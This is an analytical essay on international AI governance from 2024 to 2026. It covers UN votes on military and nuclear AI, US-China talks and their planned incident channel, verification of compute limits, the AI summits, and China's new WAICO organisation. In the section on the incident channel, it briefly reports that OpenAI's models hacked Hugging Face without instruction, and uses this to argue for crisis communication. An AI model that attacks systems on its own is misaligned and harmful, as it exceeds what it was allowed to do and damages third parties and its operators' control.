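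The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the agenda and ended early on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. By Friday, supporters of a treaty had accepted language presenting it mainly as a clarification of existing law. They then gave up the word "protocol". At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the members had replaced the first with "elaborate" and removed the second.

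News agencies confirm the overall result, but the claim that Russia objected to particular words depends largely on what delegates told Løvold. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. The decisive meeting was closed, and the draft UN report does not attribute the deadlock to any government.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument. The members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

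The missing word "negotiate" probably matters less than the words "by consensus", which were already in the 2 a.m. offer. Even if Russia had accepted that offer, it could have blocked the finished treaty two years later. The members did agree on one binding rule by consensus in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons, but few armies depended on those.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as many of the same governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. That produced a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several members, mainly countries near Russia, have recently moved to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers could still set a standard for other countries, but it would do little to protect a country that expects to fight one of those producers.

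Russia and the United States argue that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. But they don't settle how much a commander must understand about software that picks targets, or who is responsible when it picks the wrong one. Russia's claim that AI can reduce errors may be true of some weapons, which would be a reason to agree on tests to identify them.

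### Regime type, military interests and other explanations

The table shows how the nine nuclear-armed states responded to four of these texts. "No objection" means a state neither voted against nor abstained. Nearly all such states voted in favour, though a few may have been absent.

| | Military AI, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
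| United States | Against | Against | Against | Not signed |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Not signed |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Not signed |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against | Not signed |
| Britain | No objection | Against | No objection | Signed |
| France | No objection | Against | No objection | Signed |
| Pakistan | No objection | Abstained | No objection | Signed |
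| India | No objection | Abstained | No objection | Not signed |
| China | No objection | Abstained | Abstained | Not signed |

Regime type alone does not predict these positions. The United States and Israel have the same record as Russia and North Korea. Of the nine opponents of the nuclear resolution, five are democracies, counting Argentina and Israel, and four are not. Regime type may still matter a little, since seven of the ten states that opposed or abstained on the 2025 military AI resolution were authoritarian. But most authoritarian governments must have supported that resolution for it to win 167 votes.

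Britain and France provide the best evidence that military interests matter. On the same day and in the same forum, each accepted a resolution on military AI in general and rejected one on nuclear command. Their political systems and views of the UN were the same for both votes, so neither explains the difference. The difference is that the second resolution dealt specifically with nuclear weapons, which both countries have and whose possible use they prefer not to discuss.

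But military interests can't explain every country's position. Britain and the United States are both nuclear-armed democracies with advanced armed forces, yet they disagreed on three of the four texts. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the nuclear resolution even though they have no nuclear weapons. Argentina's president is a close ally of Trump, and the Central African government relies on Russian fighters, so loyalty may explain those two votes, but Burundi's is harder to explain.

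The American record may partly reflect a dislike of multilateral commitments in general, which fits it better than dislike of the UN alone. The United States has also opposed UN resolutions that were not about AI. In December 2025 it and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which 177 states supported. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which the UN's First Committee had approved without a vote from 2022 to 2025 (日本時事新聞, *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026). It also didn't sign at the A Coruña summit, which was not a UN meeting.

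China seems to prefer the UN to the summits as a forum. At A Coruña it called for a UN role, and it apparently voted for the UN resolution on military AI, but it did not sign the last two summit texts. This preference is consistent with its complaint that Western countries dominate rule-making, but doesn't explain why it abstained on the nuclear and autonomous weapons resolutions, which were also before the UN. Russia is selective too. In November 2026 it won a committee vote on its own AI resolution, which left out military uses, according to the newspaper Kommersant.

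Voting for a non-binding resolution also requires little of a government. Panama has no nuclear weapons, so it gives up nothing by demanding human control over them. Its vote shows what it wants from other states, but not what limits it would accept itself. A vote against is more informative, because the government accepts some criticism to oppose a text that nobody could enforce. RSIS infers that the nuclear powers thought even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their behaviour.

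The autonomous weapons talks show roughly how much support depends on asking little of states. About 84% of UN members voted for the 2026 resolution. The states in Stop Killer Robots' campaign count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, equal about 77% of the convention's membership, though Jurist says the count includes states that are merely open to negotiating an instrument. The 50 states that asked for a strict timetable equal only 39%. Some governments that wanted a treaty may not have joined the Irish group, so the drop in support is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. But France and Germany did join, although both have large arms industries that could build the weapons they proposed to restrict.

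## United States–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly, first under President Biden in 2024 and then under President Trump in 2026. They rarely publish a joint text and instead issue separate accounts, so the best sign of real agreement is a commitment that appears in both accounts.

| Step | American account | Chinese account | Place on the ladder of agreement |
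|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Joint statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | Communication channel, not known to be working yet |
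| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI stays under human control | Less than a joint statement |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs. Both sides called the discussion constructive. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegates had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

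The White House didn't say which misuse it meant, but it could have been surveillance, cyberattacks or both. China responded with a complaint about chips. If the White House meant surveillance, this was the closest the talks have come to addressing the police systems described earlier.

American officials urged China and Russia from May 2024 to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Xi agreed to this at a meeting with Biden in Lima on 16 November, although China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included the commitment in almost the same words.

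The published commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that warn of an attack. Some descriptions of it are broader. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), for example, says that the two leaders agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems.

The United States had already promised more in its 2022 nuclear strategy, which committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. China agreed only to human control of the decision itself. It probably gave up very little, since there is no sign that either government wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The statement has some value in an assurance game, because each side now has the other's commitment on a question where a wrong guess could be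 disastrous. But neither government supported the UN's broader resolution on the subject a year later.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start AI talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

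Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, for the talks in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. According to Bessent, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). But China's commerce ministry spokesperson did not mention an alert system, and said the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the same round of talks that covered tariff cuts and a new trade council (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

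The AI talks passed from diplomats and security officials in 2024 to trade negotiators in 2026. This has advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and can get quick answers from their presidents. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt their work on AI. Negotiating AI safety alongside chips also makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, which could be good or bad.

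On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg treats this as a contrast between the two leaders. Their tone did differ, but Trump's description of China's position may have been more accurate than it sounded, because Xi's phrase doesn't commit China to any particular limit.

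The two written accounts of the summit differ mainly in what they call the technology. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Stan reported that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the list published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the date as "in November 2026". The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

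### What the incident channel still needs

Such a channel could help keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having told them to. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have seen an attack coming from American servers and might have blamed the American government. From a quick call, they could have learned that it was an accident, which model was responsible and how to block it.

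An American official who called with a warning would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its product, and would be telling a rival what the product can do. If the attack used an unknown flaw in common software, the warning would also reveal the flaw. Each government will therefore be tempted to wait until it is sure the incident is serious, and by then the warning may be too late.

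Clear rules about when to call would reduce this temptation. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, so a hesitant official could check whether the agreement applied. The AI channel has no such published rule. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models causes a serious incident, but neither government has said publicly who would run the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

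It is also unclear which channel would handle an accident with an AI weapon. If a software error caused a Chinese naval drone to ram an American ship, the natural choice might be the crisis line between the two militaries, but they have not yet concluded the memorandum for it. Earlier lines have failed when needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined his American counterpart's call.

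### Shenzhen and the missing text

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

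Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a government can reject global rules and still make a deal with one rival.

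Bessent announced such a deal on television the next day, describing it in three ways, according to AsiaOne. He first said that, under the deal, people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and added in the same sentence that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

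Each version allows more than the one before. The first would seem to forbid a ship's defences from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, which they do because a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot. The second would allow this unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. The third would allow a general to order an attack by a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, because a human launched the operation. Even the first version has a gap, because "involved" is weaker than "in control", and an officer who watches a screen is arguably involved.

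Neither government has recorded the agreement in writing, so nobody can check which of the three versions the presidents had in mind, or whether Xi would accept any of them. The Chinese phrase about human control is consistent with all three. Bessent, who runs the Treasury rather than the armed forces, may have been speaking loosely. If the American government had wanted the first version in writing, it could have pursued that the same week at the UN conference on autonomous weapons, where it was arguing for a non-binding instrument.

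The understanding therefore falls short of the lowest rung of the ladder. It may still be useful if both armed forces received the same message from their leaders and act on it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did or do.

The exchange due in November had not taken place by 17 November, and there is no public report that it has happened since. The two governments may have held it without announcing it, or may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and there is no known plan for an AI agreement. Stan reported in September that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI, so anything new on AI would probably come from the two presidents alone.

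### What the talks left out

China's list of eight results from September includes items on Iran's nuclear programme, the Second World War and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. It contains nothing about domestic surveillance, chips or limits on AI development.

Surveillance is the least surprising omission. After Geneva, the published accounts no longer mention the American complaint about misuse. The Trump administration made the talks easier by leaving the complaint out, and it has shown little interest in the subject elsewhere.

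China did want to discuss chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests for the September visit. Xi did not get them. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had predicted before that summit that Washington would tighten its controls further. It did so in November, with the rules on rented computing. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

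Limits on AI development would have required the most from both sides, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said how valuable AI is for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

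Just before the September summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China began with the alert system and left out even the ban, although both have belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since the 1980s or earlier and would have given up nothing by repeating its rule for AI. This may be because an alert channel is easy to set up without deciding what anyone may build, whereas even a simple ban raises the question of how to verify compliance.

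### Where rivals can work together on safety

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ask which kinds of technical safety work two rivals could share without helping each other too much. Their main example is the US and China. They distinguish coordination, in which each side pursues the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which the two sides work together.

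Historical examples show that bitter rivals can still cooperate on safety. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Chinese and American scientists already work together a good deal. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most American papers have no foreign co-author.

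Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of research by four risks.

1. It could make AI in general more capable, which a government may not want if others get the benefit too. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved and also more useful.
2. It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about something else. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
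4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They then rate four areas on each risk.

| Area | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
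| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best subject for cooperation. These are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a developer should check before release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries.

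Verification research develops ways to confirm what someone has already claimed, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming the claim does not improve the model. The two sides can also agree in advance to check only properties that both know about.

Shared infrastructure does worse because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could train a dangerous model instead. Evaluations are risky to share because testers must draw out a model's best performance to find the limits of what it can do, and the techniques for this can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers may also require expert knowledge that no government wants to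 share.

These ratings help to sort out what Bessent proposed. Comparing when each government tests a model, who sees the results and which results would stop a release would count as a protocol, which is fairly safe. Testing each other's models for skill at cyberattacks would be a joint evaluation, which is much riskier. The incident channel also needs a protocol first, to define what counts as an incident and what the caller should report.

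The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and other experts could easily disagree by a step or two. All 22 researchers listed addresses in Europe or North America. Chinese researchers might worry more about verification, since China has fewer advanced chips and might not want the United States to know how many it has. Bucknall and colleagues also did not weigh the benefits of each area. Protocols look safe partly because they require so little, and two governments could agree on many of them without making any model safer.

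The good score for verification is for research on the methods. Using those methods inside the other country's data centres is a different matter.

### What inspectors would see

Suppose the two countries agreed to limit the training of any single model to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure invented for this example. An Nvidia H100 chip does up to 989 trillion operations a second, and might average 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit in about 29 days.

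Inspectors could count the chips fairly easily. A site of this size uses well over 100 megawatts, so satellites and power records would help inspectors find it. But the count shows only what the site could do. Its operator could use the same chips for those 29 days to answer customers' questions, analyse police video or plan air strikes. To confirm that nobody is breaking the limit, inspectors have to learn something about what the chips are doing.

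Governments would resist inspections of their data centres. Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspector sent to confirm the amount of computing power could also learn which security systems protect the building and where the hardware is vulnerable. A list of workloads would be worse, because it might show an enemy how much a country relies on AI to find submarines, and so how much damage a cyberattack on that building would do. A Chinese list might also show which police forces use which models, and on whom. American intelligence agencies would object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors in the data centres those agencies use.

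The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because the openness needed to expose cheating can also help one side attack the other. States can make a deal only if some level of inspection exposes cheating without helping either side attack.

An exemption for police and military computers, like those in European AI law, would probably ruin the agreement, because a government could use the exempt computers to cheat. If each country could keep 20,000 of its chips closed to inspectors, it could reach the limit with those chips in about five months.

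Ordinary policing may be easier to protect than military work. Face matching takes so little computing power that most police systems for it would fit in small sites, which negotiators could exempt from the agreement. Language models that scan what millions of people write need more computing power and may share a data centre with commercial services, so a Chinese negotiator would have more reason to worry about them.

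### Ways to check without seeing everything

Most of the proposed techniques try to give inspectors the answer to one question and no other information. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 took a similar approach to observation flights. Members could fly over each other's territory and take photographs, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution, and the country being photographed could inspect the aircraft first. The photographs were sharp enough to show a column of tanks, but not every detail of them.

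One well-known design for verifying AI training comes from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 paper Bucknall and colleagues cite. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched the record, by repeating small parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted.

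Sampling is useful because inspectors don't need to see most of the chips. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of the chips, the chance that *k* randomly chosen chips would all miss it is

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a cheat used a tenth of 100,000 chips for the run, inspectors who checked 50 chips at random would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of missing it. This assumes that the chips kept accurate records and that the cheat had not moved the run to an undeclared building. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a second line of defence, which would make such a building harder to fill.

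The sample could still include a chip that was working for the police or the army. The owner would have to show that the chip was not part of a forbidden run, ideally without revealing what it was doing. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, so a government might prove that a job stayed below the limit and keep the rest secret. For large models, such proofs have so far taken far more computing than the job itself, so they may be practical only for small samples. Another option, which takes less computing, is a sealed computer that runs the check and reports only "yes" or "no", but both sides would have to trust that computer.

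That trust is hard to establish between the United States and China. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location. China would have similar suspicions about any American chip that recorded its work for inspectors, and Americans would be as wary of one from Huawei. If the two countries developed the device together, either could hide a flaw in it that let its own chips fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also describe devices that would work with any make of chip, so neither side would have to reveal how its chips are built.

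In 2025, methods for checking the use of computing power were described as "nascent". Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, was even less ready for language models. A treaty that depended on these techniques would have been premature then, and neither the United States nor China has since said it is working on them.

The United States and China could start working together on verification before the techniques are ready, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each, to test whether their instruments could verify a limit that the two governments had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. The limit came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared AI research cluster where both sides could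 try out verification methods. They rate shared infrastructure as one of the riskier areas for cooperation, but a small cluster with old chips and a published model would contain very little worth stealing.

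## AI summits, the United Nations and China's new AI organization

The United States and China can settle a lot between themselves, but the results will also affect about 190 other governments, mostly as users of AI models that foreign companies build. Since 2023 these governments have had some say at a series of AI summits and at the United Nations, and in July 2026 China added its own organisation. These forums deal mainly with civilian AI. No government has conceded very much in any of them, so a government's reasons for signing or refusing are usually more informative than whether it signed.

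### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had wanted to exclude China from the summit. The declaration is one of the clearest cases of China and the main democracies endorsing, in the same text, the view that AI poses shared risks.

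It was also easy to sign, because the signatories only recognised a danger and promised to keep discussing it. On the second day a smaller group, including Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help to test new models before release. China had helped to describe the danger but was not part of this agreement, which was the first practical response to it.

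| Summit | Main subject of the text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers from the most capable models | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
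| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

It isn't clear why China did not sign at Seoul. It had accepted stronger language about AI's dangers six months earlier, so it probably didn't refuse because it objected to the subject.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance thought governments were worrying too much about danger. He told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The British government thought the text showed too little concern about danger, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

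India's AI Impact Summit focused mostly on access, skills and economic growth. More than 80 governments endorsed the final declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the declaration because it created no binding rules or governing body.

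Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories almost tripled while the texts moved away from catastrophic risk. The number grew partly because Britain invited only about 30 governments and India invited far more. Governments also find it much easier to agree that AI should benefit everyone than to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

### The safety institutes and China's place among them

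The most useful result of Bletchley was probably two government testing bodies, the British and American AI Safety Institutes, which their governments announced around the time of the summit. Their staff test models for dangerous skills, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with AI companies.

The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. When Britain's became the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. Much of its work already dealt with those risks, so the practical change seems to have been small.

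The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and look for back doors. That September it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but the centre now has the job of helping America compete as well as its original job of finding dangerous behaviour in any model, and Chinese developers have little reason to help it with either.

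In November 2024, nine governments and the European Commission launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Its members include Kenya and Singapore, but not China. They compare methods and run joint tests. At the end of 2025, they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

At first China had no institute to send, but in February 2025 several Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because it is a coalition of existing bodies, a foreign partner still has to work out which members can do what.

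Some Chinese researchers seem to think well of the network. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mainly Chinese group with some foreign contributors, lists it among the American contributions to AI governance. The report also criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking.

Whether the network should admit China depends on what the members do together. Agreeing on written procedures would carry little risk by Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, while joint evaluations would carry more. The members could therefore invite Chinese researchers to work on methods but exclude them from tests of unreleased models. Working with the American centre would still be awkward, because part of its job is to find faults in Chinese products.

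### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and it then passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China co-sponsored it, the Morning Star reported.

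The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development and covers only non-military uses. It calls for respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* noted that the resolution includes a pledge to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

Taken literally, this pledge would restrict the police in Xinjiang. But China could support it because it denies that its systems violate human rights, and the resolution gives nobody the power to check whether they do. American diplomats had also made the text easier for the United States to accept by leaving out the armed forces.

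The Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July, again without a vote, and the United States supported it. The resolution dealt with capacity-building, which at the UN means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Chinese diplomats could quote against chip controls. The Biden administration evidently decided it could accept the phrase, and it kept the controls.

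### A scientific panel and a place to talk

In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN statement of principles on technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on governing it. The UN General Assembly settled the details by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025).

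The panel's 40 members review existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and write an annual report. They have no regulatory power. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. The project excluded military AI from early on. A draft of the rules, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), describes the Compact as a set of commitments for the "non-military domain".

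Negotiators weakened the Dialogue before they adopted it. Under an earlier draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for international AI governance. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*). The change matters because governments bargain over every word of a declaration, expecting others to quote it at them later.

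The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel summarises research, which can't stifle technology, so the Americans were probably worried about what might follow, as in the vote on military AI two months earlier.

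Other governments supported the panel but wanted different things from it:

- The EU stressed scientific independence. Fifteen other countries joined its statement, including Israel, which had sided with the United States on military AI.
- Britain asked the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.
- China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work.
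- Ukraine backed the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank.

China's request could affect what the panel says about safety. The panel's forty members have limited time to write each annual report, so covering training programmes will leave less time for covering loss of control. Many developing countries would probably choose the training programmes, and that choice is hard to fault given the problems they face now.

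The first Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. The panel presented its evidence there, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, IT-Online reported. That is an improvement on Bletchley, where Britain chose the guests, but it is worth much less to governments that can't afford to send an expert.

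### Company heads at the Security Council

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies asked the Council for shared rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the proposal described earlier, which would start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

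Companies rarely ask diplomats to regulate them. These companies may have been sincerely worried, and may also have preferred one set of rules to dozens. They made their request to a body in which the United States has a veto, in the same month that President Trump dismissed AI regulation at the General Assembly.

Pakistan, an elected member of the Council, warned against safety turning into "denial of technology". It presumably fears that rich countries will write the tests, pass their own models and then refuse to sell chips or software to countries that fail. This is close to the complaint behind China's resolutions on "peaceful uses", but Pakistan does not oppose limits on AI in general. That February it had signed the A Coruña declaration on military AI, which China and the United States had not signed.

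This fear is reasonable. American chip controls have served several purposes over the years, and a buyer refused a licence cannot easily tell whether the reason was safety or rivalry.

But some safety measures involve denying people technology. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, a developer that withheld its weights from terrorists would also have to withhold them from nearly every university in Lahore. Negotiators could make this easier to accept by guaranteeing access through a supervised service, so that a Pakistani hospital could use the model without holding a copy. The guarantee would have to hold even if Pakistan quarrelled with the developer's government, or Pakistan would still depend on foreign goodwill.

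### What WAICO is and who joined it

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, but until the signing no country had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the founding agreement of WAICO, which will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, work through "extensive consultation" and take a "people-centered approach". It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

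Xinhua mentions no power to inspect laboratories, set binding standards or penalise members, and Chinese state media would probably have reported such a power if the founders had created one. WAICO therefore looks like a place to meet, and perhaps a way to distribute training and equipment. The founders have formally agreed to run an organisation together, which is very different from agreeing to binding rules on AI.

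Stan, citing Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. This makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. Xinhua also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Of the eleven countries named here, including China, Freedom House rates only Brazil "free". It rates Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia "partly free" and the other seven "not free".

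The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the EU did not join. Neither did most developing countries, since the 29 countries that joined are only 15% of the UN's membership. Some governments may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

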